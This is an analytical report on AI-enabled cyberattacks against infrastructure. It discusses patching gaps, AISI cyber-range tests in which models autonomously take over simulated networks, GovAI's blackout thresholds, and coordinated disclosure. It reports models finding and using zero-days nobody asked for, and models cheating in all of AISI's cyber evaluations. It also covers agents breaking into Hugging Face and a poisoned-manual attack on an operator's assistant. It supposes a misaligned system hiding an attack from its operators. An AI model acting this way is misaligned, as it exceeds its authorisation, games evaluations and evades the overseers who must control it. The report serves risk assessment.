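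This gap also seems to be where attackers are making progress. Greig reports Google's conclusion that the growth in exploitation comes from attackers quickly exploiting flaws that already have a fix, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". If so, defenders are good at finding flaws but bad at getting the fixes installed. Finding more flaws would then help an organisation in the first column of the table above and harm one in the last.

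### Organisations that don't install the fix

Murphy and Stone base their main objection to the optimists on this difference. They accept that AI will help defenders, and they expect defenders eventually to gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders on their networks. But the theory of the offence-defence balance rests on the assumption that defenders who face more attacks will invest more, and soon enough to matter. Google does this, though most companies do not, least of all trailing-edge organisations. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

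Cheaper attacks make it riskier to neglect security, as the example of the small water utility showed. AI also shortens the time defenders have to install a fix before attackers can exploit the flaw. An attacker can have a model compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the fix repaired, and write an exploit that works against anyone who has not installed it. One researcher did this for several serious flaws within hours, using public information and a model from 2024.

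Their example of a trailing-edge organisation is Equifax, a large American credit agency with a security department and regular audits. In March 2017 the US government warned it about a critical flaw in a component of its websites. Staff patched what they knew about within days but missed one old application, because the company relied on employees to remember which software ran where. Attackers got in that May and stole the records of about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. Auditors had told the company years earlier to keep a proper inventory and automate its patching.

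Murphy and Stone agree that AI could probably have found the forgotten application, but they argue that someone would have had to buy the tool, connect it to a set of old systems unlike any other company's, and pay to keep it running. Equifax had failed to follow simpler advice. They also doubt that companies can wait until after an attack to catch up, as many do now. Modernising can take years, and specialists would be scarce after a wave of attacks. Much of the harm from waiting also falls on customers and the public rather than on the companies.

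The best answer to this argument is that a trailing-edge organisation can leave its security to somebody better at it. A flaw in PHP that developers fixed on 21 October 2026 provided an unusually clear test of this. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* followed 87,865 websites that were not yet showing a fixed version the day after the fix. On networks where the hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 96% showed a fixed version within two days of the fix, without the website owners doing anything. On cloud servers whose owners install their own updates, the figure was 13% after two days and 23% after two weeks. By then, the US government had listed the flaw as one that attackers were using.

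IPinfo relied on the version number each website reported, so it may have missed some servers that received the fix without a change of number. That is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The result suggests that small organisations could benefit from AI defence without security expertise of their own if they rent their software from a company that is good at security. They would also depend more on that company, whose mistakes would affect all its customers at once.

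Renting software is harder when it runs a machine on the premises. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a controller that supermarkets use for refrigeration, and Clubic reports that VulnCheck's decoys recorded the first attempted attack an hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US vulnerability database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes for the device in March, so owners could only disconnect it from the internet or replace it. Schneier's argument that a fix permanently denies a flaw to attackers does not apply to this device, or to much other operational technology, because no fix is coming.

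Healey therefore expects AI defence to benefit first a "security one percent" with money and skilled staff, and customers of the big technology platforms. Industrial equipment, medical devices and old hospital hardware would mostly lack that protection. He thinks defenders may win eventually, but only after "years of hell". In *The Coming Hackastrophe* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson also expects a few bad years, because flaws are easier to exploit than to patch and insecure software takes time to replace. He predicts that people would respond by using less software and simpler versions of it. Neither writer explains in detail why the transition should last years rather than decades.

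The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February that it was still uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. The report came out two months before Mythos Preview. The figures since then do not settle the question either, but they suggest that the answer depends on the defender. A browser maker that finds most of its own flaws and updates its users automatically may already be past the peak in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, while a water utility with equipment that nobody patches cannot get there by searching harder for flaws.

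Even a successful AI defence could create a new weak point. Healey notes that it would probably work best when centralised, which would leave most of the world relying on a few American and Chinese companies. He points to the US government's brief shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in 2026. A hospital or power company that depended on one of those models to keep intruders out would have lost that protection.

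## How well AI systems carry out cyberattacks

The number of attacks organisations face will depend partly on how much of an attack AI can carry out by itself. The number of skilled people still limits the number of attacks if AI only helps with parts of the work, but if AI can do everything, the main limit is the cost of computing. Agents broke into real companies in the incidents of summer 2026, but these were accidents, so they are little guide to how often agents would succeed. Controlled tests give better estimates. By December 2026, the strongest models could repeatedly take over a simulated company network with no human help, though none of the simulated networks AISI used had people defending it. There is much less evidence on attacks against industrial equipment.

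### What different tests can show

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model exploits a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden flag. AISI grades its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels, including "apprentice" (roughly one to three years in cybersecurity), "practitioner" (three to ten) and "expert" (more than ten). In December 2025 models solved apprentice puzzles about half the time, up from under 10% two years earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert puzzles. No model had solved an expert puzzle before April 2025.

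Scores also depend on how much computing a model may use. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview scored about 85% on apprentice puzzles and 93% on the harder practitioner ones. AISI allowed it 50 million tokens (fragments of words a model reads and writes) for each attempt at the harder puzzles, but only 2.5 million for the easier ones.

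A puzzle tests one skill, while a real intrusion can take dozens of steps. A model that completes each step 95% of the time, with no retries, would finish a 32-step attack only 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. A modest gain in reliability can therefore look like a sudden leap in attack capability. Real agents can retry failed steps, so the effect is probably weaker for them. Ghanem (2025) adds in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that puzzles are a poor guide to how a model would cope with defenders' monitoring.

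Some tests ask a model to write exploits for known flaws in real software. This skill threatens owners who are slow to install fixes. However, a model may do well on these tests only because it read about the flaws in training. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench. To address the training problem, OpenAI then tested its models on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra still did much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for.

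Memorized training data is less of a problem in tests that require a model to find new flaws, but failure is harder to interpret because there may have been nothing to find. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and judged that it could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in those with the strongest protection (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

Testers use a cyber range to find out whether a model can carry out a whole attack. A cyber range is a simulated network of many computers, and each step of the attack depends on the ones before it.

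### The 32-step company network

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and must reach a protected database and steal its contents. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, so that a model gets credit for partial progress. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

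Opus 4.6 got through 16 steps on average but never completed the attack. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete it. AISI later received a version of Mythos Preview from later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for this version alongside those for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Company network, 32 steps | Industrial control system, 7 steps |
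|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | No completion reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models precisely. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good at the company network, a gap as large as three successes versus six would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The evidence that models improved over the spring is stronger, because several completed a range that no earlier model had completed.

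Tests outside Britain had recently produced less alarming results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a February report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, found that models solved easy and medium puzzles but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The models were bad at correcting their own mistakes, so they often succeeded on their first try or not at all. An agent with that weakness would rarely finish a task of 32 steps.

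The two sets of results are compatible because the Shanghai researchers used models available by the end of January, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 but not Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Their finding fairly describes many models in use at the time, but it was out of date for the best ones within two months. In June another group, the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested models on an open set of ranges. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that the models completed a "non-trivial fraction" of realistic attack tasks and found some flaws that the designers had not included.

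### The industrial control system

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower, the test range most directly relevant to power and water, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed the test, but it got stuck among the office-type computers. AISI therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking operational technology. The result offers utilities little reassurance, since a later model might get past the office computers and complete the remaining steps easily.

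The newer checkpoint completed the range in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a 7% success rate would matter to an operator if an attacker could try many times without anyone noticing.

The same checkpoint did worse on Cooling Tower, the seven-step industrial network, than on the 32-step company network. If all the steps within a range were equally hard and the model had one try at each, its results would imply a success rate per step of about 98% on the company network and 84% on Cooling Tower. The steps in Cooling Tower are probably larger or more difficult.

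This result shows that an AI system can complete a simulated industrial attack. It is weak evidence about real plants, whose equipment differs from site to site and may lack the weaknesses that AISI put into the range.

### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, that length was 16 minutes.

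In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' figure was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Doubling every eight months multiplies the figure by 2.8 in a year (2^(12/8)), while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by nearly six (2^(12/4.7)). When AISI left out any single model, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's tests of general software work imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

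Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either estimate predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and its puzzles are too short to show which. The longest would take a person 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so nobody knows how long a task must be before the model starts to fail. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

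The token limit makes old and new models comparable, but newer models gain more from extra computing, so a low limit hides part of their advantage. In a later summary, AISI says that raising the limit changes how fast the best models appear to improve. The doubling time is best read as strong evidence of rapid progress, but the measured rate depends on the test. It does not mean that attacks become twice as harmful every few months, because a longer task is not necessarily more damaging.

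### A network with no planted route

AISI expected that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models, so it built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security. The range has separate corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated computer for administrators' work, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted way through, so the model had to find its own route to administrator control of the research network.

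AISI published the results of its hardest cybersecurity test on 1 December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished; an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours. Its median was 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

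These results are stronger evidence than three successes in ten, because even a model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed in 12 runs in a row only about once in 20. AISI also saw behaviour that it had not seen on any earlier range. The models formed theories about how the network's protections worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This suggests that AI can do more than follow routes that people have laid out for it.

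The models had some help. AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers, although they still had no passwords. Zero Energy, like the earlier ranges, therefore provides little evidence about whether models can break in from outside. The summer's incidents provide some, since agents broke into Hugging Face over the internet.

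The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable as a claim about the models' skill, since better supporting software, more computing power or human guidance might improve their results. But the findings don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, which may not make the same mistakes.

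### Defenders, safeguards and cost

None of these ranges had a security team that could detect and remove an intruder. The spring tests also didn't penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms on a real network. Zero Energy added automatic protection on individual computers, but no person or AI responded to what it detected.

Irregular's results suggest that this omission matters. Astra scored 100% on the network attack tests but 52% on the tests of avoiding detection, compared with 94% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An intruder that evaded each of four independent checks 52% of the time would get past all four only about 7% of the time. In the Nuwa study, models did change their code to get around protection on individual computers, so they have some ability to avoid detection.

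But detection helps only if somebody acts on it, and some of the accidental break-ins disclosed that summer went unnoticed for days or longer. A test without defenders may be unrealistic for a large bank but fairly accurate for a small utility outside working hours.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly said the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies' networks by themselves, Help Net Security reports.

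AISI switches off the filters that developers use to block hacking requests, to measure the most a model can do. Its scores therefore don't show how much help a criminal could get from the public version. They are a better guide to the help available to a developer's own staff, to someone who has stolen a model or got around its filters, and to users of open-weight models, whose safeguards are often easy to remove.

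Open-weight models are weaker than closed ones for now. In AISI's tests the best of them, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, and a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, assuming the gap between open and closed models stays about the same. AISI warned that it could not predict from this comparison whether open models would repeat the jumps of spring 2026.

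At these prices, even a small gang could afford to try many targets. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than many professionals charge for an hour's work. A real attack on a company would cost more than $168, because the attacker would also have to get in, stay hidden and deal with unfamiliar systems.

In July 2026, AISI reported that it found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A score can therefore overstate a model's skill unless someone checks how the model reached the goal.

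### How far a range resembles an operator's network

Zero Energy was small, with no real users and none of the forgotten systems that organisations accumulate over the years. It also ran entirely on the company's own computers, while most organisations now use cloud services for logins and security. Infrastructure operators differ from the simulations in other ways. They mix old equipment with modern office systems and have few opportunities to test changes (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*).

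Some of these differences would help an attacker, since an old controller that nobody can patch may be easier to break into than anything in Zero Energy. Others would make an attack harder, because a pumping station may have equipment and wiring that only its own engineers have documented, whereas a model attacking Windows computers can draw on extensive public writing. AISI could test how much this matters by running the same model on several simulated plants with different equipment, including some with little public documentation.

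## From a break-in to a prolonged infrastructure failure

A model passes AISI's tests once it has taken over a simulated network or completed an attack on one industrial system. The harm to people who rely on a service grows with how many places fail and how long they stay down, and both depend mostly on what happens after the break-in. Attackers have cut off electricity several times, but no known cyberattack has left a large region without power for days.

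### What has to follow a break-in

An intruder who gets into a control room's computers still has to know how the machines will respond to commands. Power stations and pumping stations have devices that disconnect equipment before it is damaged, and operators who notice strange readings. A badly chosen command may only stop one machine until an engineer resets it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, argues that attackers need deep knowledge of each target, and that this need has protected infrastructure even though its software is full of flaws. It expects AI to lower that barrier by helping attackers study targets and write attack code faster.

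The intruder also has to reach many sites. The US grid consists of three large networks shared by thousands of utilities with different budgets, staff and security standards, according to *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS sees this mainly as a weakness, because the differences prevent a uniform defence and trouble in one region can spread to others. But the differences also mean that work done to attack one utility may be little use against the next.

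If sites fail one at a time, neighbouring sites can often make up the lost supply, and other operators have time to check their own systems. An attacker who wants the sites to fail together must stay hidden at the first ones while preparing the last.

Finally, to prolong the failure, an attacker has to stop engineers from restoring service, which they can often do by reloading software or working the switches by hand. The attacker would have to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, keep breaking back in, or disable whatever the engineers need for recovery. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, told Axios that he worries about attackers disabling backup systems as well as cutting power.

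### What attacks on power grids have done

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power at three Ukrainian distribution companies within 30 minutes of one another. ASIS International (2017) calls this the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power cut. The attackers got in through deceptive emails, according to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016). OT Security Notes (2026) attributes the attack to Sandworm, a Russian state group, and says the outages lasted one to six hours. The companies restored power by switching to manual operation.

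E-ISAC, through which North American electricity companies share security information, rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low in its *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). It counted up to 225,000 affected customers. A customer is an account with the power company, which may serve one person, a family or a factory. Later accounts often give the number of customers as a number of people. ASIS International writes of 225,000 people, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* of more than 200,000. If the average account served 2.5 people, about 560,000 people lost power.

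Attackers have since become more ambitious, with mixed results. MRO, which oversees grid reliability in central North America, says that Sandworm caused large outages at a Ukrainian utility in 2022, alongside several physical attacks, and wiped computers days later. In December 2025, attackers hit several sites across Poland's grid at once, including heat and power plants and the systems that manage wind and solar farms. Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-affiliated Electrum hackers linked to cyberattack on Polish power grid* reports that the security company Dragos blamed a Russian state group with medium confidence. MRO, apparently describing the same attack, says that Sandworm targeted 30 small generating sites and damaged key equipment at one beyond repair. The attack caused no power cuts, and Poland's prime minister said the country had stopped it, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms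 Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*.

Of the publicly known attacks, the one in Poland came closest to the kind that could cause a national blackout. It shows that a capable group can break into dozens of sites at once, but that doing so, and even destroying some equipment, may not cut off anyone's electricity.

Two incidents in 2026 are harder to interpret. In January, Caracas lost power as American forces seized Venezuela's president. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) attributes the outage to manipulation of the grid's control systems, not to bombs. If that is right, a leading state can black out a capital when it chooses to, but the raid needed darkness for only a short time. In July, a cyberattack reportedly shut down a British power plant for four days, much longer than the Ukrainian outages. However, TrendAI's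 *UK Power Facility Cyberattack Shutdown* says the wider power supply was unaffected and many technical details are unknown.

Physical sabotage has sometimes caused larger power losses than cyberattacks. On 3 January 2026, left-wing activists in Berlin started a fire that left 45,000 households without power for five days, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Rising Attacks on Power Grids Push Utilities to Prepare*. That is up to 5.4 million household-hours without electricity. The 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine caused at most 1.35 million customer-hours, assuming every customer lost power for the full six hours. Crews in Berlin had to rebuild what the arsonists had burned, whereas the Ukrainian companies could switch the power back on.

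### The $100 billion blackout

In July 2026, Matthew van der Merwe of GovAI estimated in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that an AI-enabled cyberattack on the grid would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage. He described this as about 10,000 times more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record.

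A week has 168 hours, so the scenario amounts to 16.8 billion person-hours without power. This implies a cost of about $6 per person per hour, or $1,000 each for the week. The Ukrainian blackout of 2015 was between about 5,000 and 75,000 times smaller, depending on how one reads the figures, and GovAI's factor of 10,000 falls within that range:

| People cut off in Ukraine | Average time without power | Person-hours | How many times larger GovAI's scenario is |
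|---|---|---|---|
| 225,000 (one per customer) | 1 hour | 225,000 | About 75,000 |
| 225,000 (one per customer) | 6 hours | 1.35 million | About 12,000 |
| 562,500 (2.5 per customer) | 3 hours | 1.7 million | About 10,000 |
| 562,500 (2.5 per customer) | 6 hours | 3.4 million | About 5,000 |

In the third row, the scenario cuts off about 180 times as many people for 56 times as long, so an attacker would have to improve greatly in both reach and duration. The gap would be smaller if a cyberattack caused the Caracas blackout. Assuming three million people there lost power for 12 hours, GovAI's scenario would be only about 470 times larger.

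GovAI's cost estimate is rough. In 2015, the insurer Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge imagined a cyberattack that blacked out 15 states and Washington, DC. According to Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout*, the attack would leave 93 million people without power and cost $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Even the lower figure is about $2,600 per person, well over twice GovAI's estimate. Costs also don't rise evenly with time, because food in a freezer survives the first few hours and a hospital's generator may run for days before its fuel is gone.

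GovAI examined two ways attackers might cause such a blackout. In the first, they physically damage critical grid equipment, so power cannot return until crews repair or replace it. In the second, they set off a cascading blackout, in which each failure overloads or disconnects something else, and then keep the grid from recovering.

The Iberian blackout of April 2025 shows how quickly the first half of the second method can happen. The IEA explains that operators' efforts to stabilize power flows raised the voltage on the Spanish grid. Generators disconnected, which pushed the voltage up further and made others disconnect. The system collapsed within seconds, and Portugal and a small part of France also lost power. The World Economic Forum's *Iberian blackout* notes that no cyberattack was involved. Most customers had power again by the next morning, so an attacker who started such a cascade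 would still have to stop engineers from restarting the grid for another six days, while those engineers looked for the intruder and could disconnect suspect computers.

GovAI found no single technical obstacle in either method that AI would need to overcome. Attackers seem to be limited instead by their organisational capacity to combine different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. This is consistent with an older Council on Foreign Relations memo, which described security measures as unlikely to stop a determined and capable attacker from getting into the grid.

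If GovAI is right, tests of individual skills will reveal little about this danger. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) uses the approach behind such tests. It divided 13 past attacks into phases and had experts estimate how much it would cost a typical Google security specialist to repeat each phase without AI. These estimates help show where AI might save attackers money. But the two infrastructure attacks in the set, the 2015 attack in Ukraine and Stuxnet, each struck only a few sites, so even exact costs for every phase would leave out the difficulty of running a hundred such operations at once.

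### Why GovAI prefers a lower threshold

AI developers often decide in advance which capabilities will make them adopt expensive safeguards. GovAI concludes that a $100 billion grid attack is a poor basis for safeguards designed specifically to prevent one.

An AI that let fairly unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably already pose worse dangers in other areas. Developers should have responded to those first, so a warning about the grid would add little.

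GovAI thinks the leading states may already be able to cause a blackout on this scale, but that outside a war the prospect of retaliation seems to restrain them. If so, it is unclear how making the attack easier would affect the risk. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives a reason not to rely heavily on this restraint. The record of mild cyberattacks comes from a period of relative peace between the states most capable of serious ones, so it is weak evidence of what those states would do in a war.

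GovAI considers attacks costing $10 billion "qualitatively easier" and possibly more useful as thresholds. At its implied rate of $6 per person-hour, an outage would cost that much if 10 million people lost power for a week or 70 million lost it for a day. The lower threshold may be so much easier to reach because a cascade that engineers cleared up within 24 hours could be enough, so the attacker would not have to keep the grid down while they tried to restore it. The attack would still be about 1,000 times the size of the Ukrainian one.

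*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario with an even smaller attack, in which a state wants the option of cutting off power to about a million American customers during a crisis. The state aims to cause billions of dollars of damage without making retaliation certain. At GovAI's rate, and with 2.5 people per customer, a day without power would cost only about $360 million, and a week would cost about $2.5 billion. Reaching billions would therefore take either a long outage or customers that lose unusually large amounts of money without power, such as factories.

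The choice of threshold matters because OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm began at hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer that considered only damage on that scale could correctly conclude that its model did not enable a national blackout, and release it even though it made a $10 billion blackout much easier. GovAI still regards the $100 billion scenario as useful for understanding smaller attacks on infrastructure.

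### Could cooperating agents supply the missing coordination?

If attackers mainly lack organisation, large numbers of AI agents might provide it. Grey and Segerie expect AI to remove the limits on human attackers and allow automated attacks on thousands of systems at once. At Hugging Face, about 700 agents worked together without anyone planning it, although they were attacking a single company.

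Labour is the easiest part to estimate. The time an operation takes is roughly the hours of human work it would need, divided by the number of agents, their speed compared with a person, and the share of their effort that goes into the attack. Suppose 100 targets each need 10,000 hours of skilled work, a total of one million hours, which would occupy 500 people for a year. If 700 agents worked only on the attack, each five times as fast as an expert, they would finish in 12 days. If they had to hide the attack from their operators and could spend only 1% of their effort on it, they would need more than three years. Labour is therefore much less of an obstacle for a person misusing AI than for a misaligned system under supervision.

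Attackers can also make up for unreliable agents by attacking more sites. In AISI's spring tests on a simulated industrial system, the best success rate was 30%. If agents succeeded independently at that rate against real sites, and a wide blackout required 50 sites to fail, attacking 100 sites would almost never be enough, but attacking 200 would cause a blackout about 95% of the time. Similarly, in the Lloyd's scenario, only 10% of the targeted generators had to go down to cause a widespread blackout.

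But this calculation leaves out the defenders, who get another chance to notice an intruder at every extra site. If each site has a 1% chance of noticing in a given month, an attacker preparing at 200 sites has only a 2% chance of going unnoticed for two months. If the preparations take a week, the chance rises to 63%. So speed may be the most valuable thing AI offers this kind of attacker. One discovery might not end the campaign, but agents that run on the same model will tend to leave similar traces, so a utility that found an intruder could tell the others what to look for.

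Some delays do not depend on labour. An attacker may have to wait for an employee to open a message, or for a plant to reach the state in which an attack would work. Agents can wait at many sites at once, but they cannot shorten the wait. More agents would not necessarily know more about poorly documented equipment, and they would also have to coordinate across networks that defenders were watching. The agents at Hugging Face, by contrast, exchanged messages for days without interference.

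GovAI's finding is therefore less reassuring than it may seem, because better agents would ease the shortage of organised labour, perhaps within a few years. The second half of the attack, keeping power off for a week, would be harder for them because the defenders would by then know about it.

### Failures that need no broken machinery

An attacker can stop essential services without damaging a power grid. Hospitals, shops and government offices also depend on cloud services to run their software, identity systems to let staff log in, and payment systems to move their money. Attacking one of these suppliers avoids much of the difficulty of coordinating separate attacks, because the supplier already connects to thousands of customers. The American Security Project notes that infrastructure operators now spread their data and operations across their own servers, public clouds and outside suppliers,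 which gives intruders more ways in.

AI could become another shared supplier of this kind. Thapa and colleagues imagine a company that runs high-voltage power lines and gives its staff an AI assistant to help with faults and maintenance. An attacker alters one of the manuals or notices that the assistant consults, without ever touching the grid's controls. During an emergency, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible action, and a tired operator accepts it. The action puts more strain on neighbouring systems, and other automated tools reuse the false information, which makes the cause harder to find.

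Such an attack would be hard to foresee from a map of power lines and pipes, because the connections run through shared models, data and software. It could also hit several companies at once if they used the same assistant. The example is hypothetical, and the attack would work only if the operator had authority to act on the assistant's advice and no protective device prevented the result.

Attacks on data have caused wider damage than attacks on machinery. NotPetya, a computer worm built without AI, cost about $10 billion without breaking any machinery, which already exceeds the level GovAI suggests for the grid. GovAI's companion report from the same month, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), models how AI could help people build worms that damage data. CSIS's *Who Pays?* finds that the cost to an economy can reach billions when an attack breaches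 several firms and disrupts others that rely on them.

These routes make widespread failure easier, but the failure won't necessarily last. A cloud company can restore its service for everyone at once if its backups are intact, and it has more engineers than any water utility. The worst case would be an attacker who had also reached the backups, or had altered records instead of deleting them. A bank that has lost yesterday's transactions can reload a copy, but if it cannot tell which balances are false, it may have to stay closed while staff check them, and every bank that trades with it has a reason to wait until they finish. A failed identity system could lock out the engineers who would repair it.

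Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expects a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry. He told Axios that attackers would have no reason to use up their best methods on everything at once. This argument is persuasive for a state that wants to keep some methods in reserve, but it applies less to a group that wants as much destruction as possible, or to a worm that nobody can control once it is released.

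### When disruption becomes collapse

Even the $100 billion blackout would not cause the United States to collapse. The loss is about a third of one per cent of annual US economic output, and most of the country would still have power and could send crews, fuel and equipment. The number of deaths could still make it a catastrophe, since the Lloyd's study projected that mortality would rise as health and safety systems failed.

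Johansmeyer (2025) compared several past blackouts and found no significant civil unrest. He uses unrest as a test because many writers treat it as a sign of an extreme event, and because the damage from cyberattacks is often reversible. The comparison helps correct the idea that social order collapses soon after a city loses power. It is weaker evidence about harm that doesn't cause unrest, such as deaths among people who rely on medical equipment at home. It also cannot show how people would behave if they stopped expecting the power to return.

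A blackout becomes much harder to end when it disables the services engineers need to restore power. The British government plans for a sudden loss of electricity across the whole country, which it says a cyberattack, extreme weather or technical failures could cause. In *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*, the UK Cabinet Office expects the loss to spread to phones, the internet, water, sewage, fuel and gas, and to cause deaths. Engineers restarting a grid need to talk to one another and refuel their vehicles and generators. If the phones fail before the engineers finish, each remaining step takes longer, and more backup supplies run out in the meantime.

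Lasting failure therefore requires several things to go wrong together. So many sites have to fail that manual operation can't cover them. Spare equipment has to be scarce or damaged, and communications have to fail before the grid is back. The attacker also has to remain able to interfere, or the damage has to be physical. In *Weathering the Storm*, Stockton (2026) proposes defending against cascading blackouts by breaking up a grid so that some areas can run by themselves, which would make the first condition less likely. Poor organisation makes all these conditions worse, and CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* says that American agencies already need better coordination and clearer leadership for much smaller incidents.

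Russia has bombed Ukraine's power stations and substations for years, causing worse infrastructure failures than any cyberattack has. In January 2026 it intensified its attacks on Kyiv's heating and electricity during a freeze. The attacks have killed people and left cities cold and dark for long periods, but crews have kept restoring power, partly with equipment from other countries. A cyberattack that hit those countries at the same time would take away that help.

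## Whether disclosure and patching can keep pace

An attacker can make many sites fail together much more easily if the sites all run software with the same unrepaired flaw. Coordinated disclosure is meant to get such flaws repaired before attackers learn about them. It suited a time when skilled people found serious flaws slowly, but AI now finds them by the thousand. Two cases from 2026 show how well the method copes: Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a powerful model to search their own software for flaws, and a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP.

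### Ninety days, or 45 after a patch

By convention, someone who finds a flaw publishes the details 90 days later. If a patch comes out sooner, the finder instead waits about 45 days from the patch so that users have time to install it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Suppose a researcher finds and reports a flaw on 1 January. If the maintainers release a patch on 1 February, the researcher publishes the details around 18 March. If they never release one, the researcher publishes on 1 April. The threat of publication discourages maintainers from ignoring the report and leaving users exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

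Waiting 90 days to disclose a flaw makes sense only if other people are unlikely to find it in that time. If the chance of rediscovery is 5% a month, the chance over three months is 14%. If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 40%, the three-month chance rises to 78%, and some of the finders may be criminals. The risk also grows with the number of undisclosed flaws. A company that holds 800 of them, each with a 1% monthly chance of rediscovery, should expect other people to find about eight every month.

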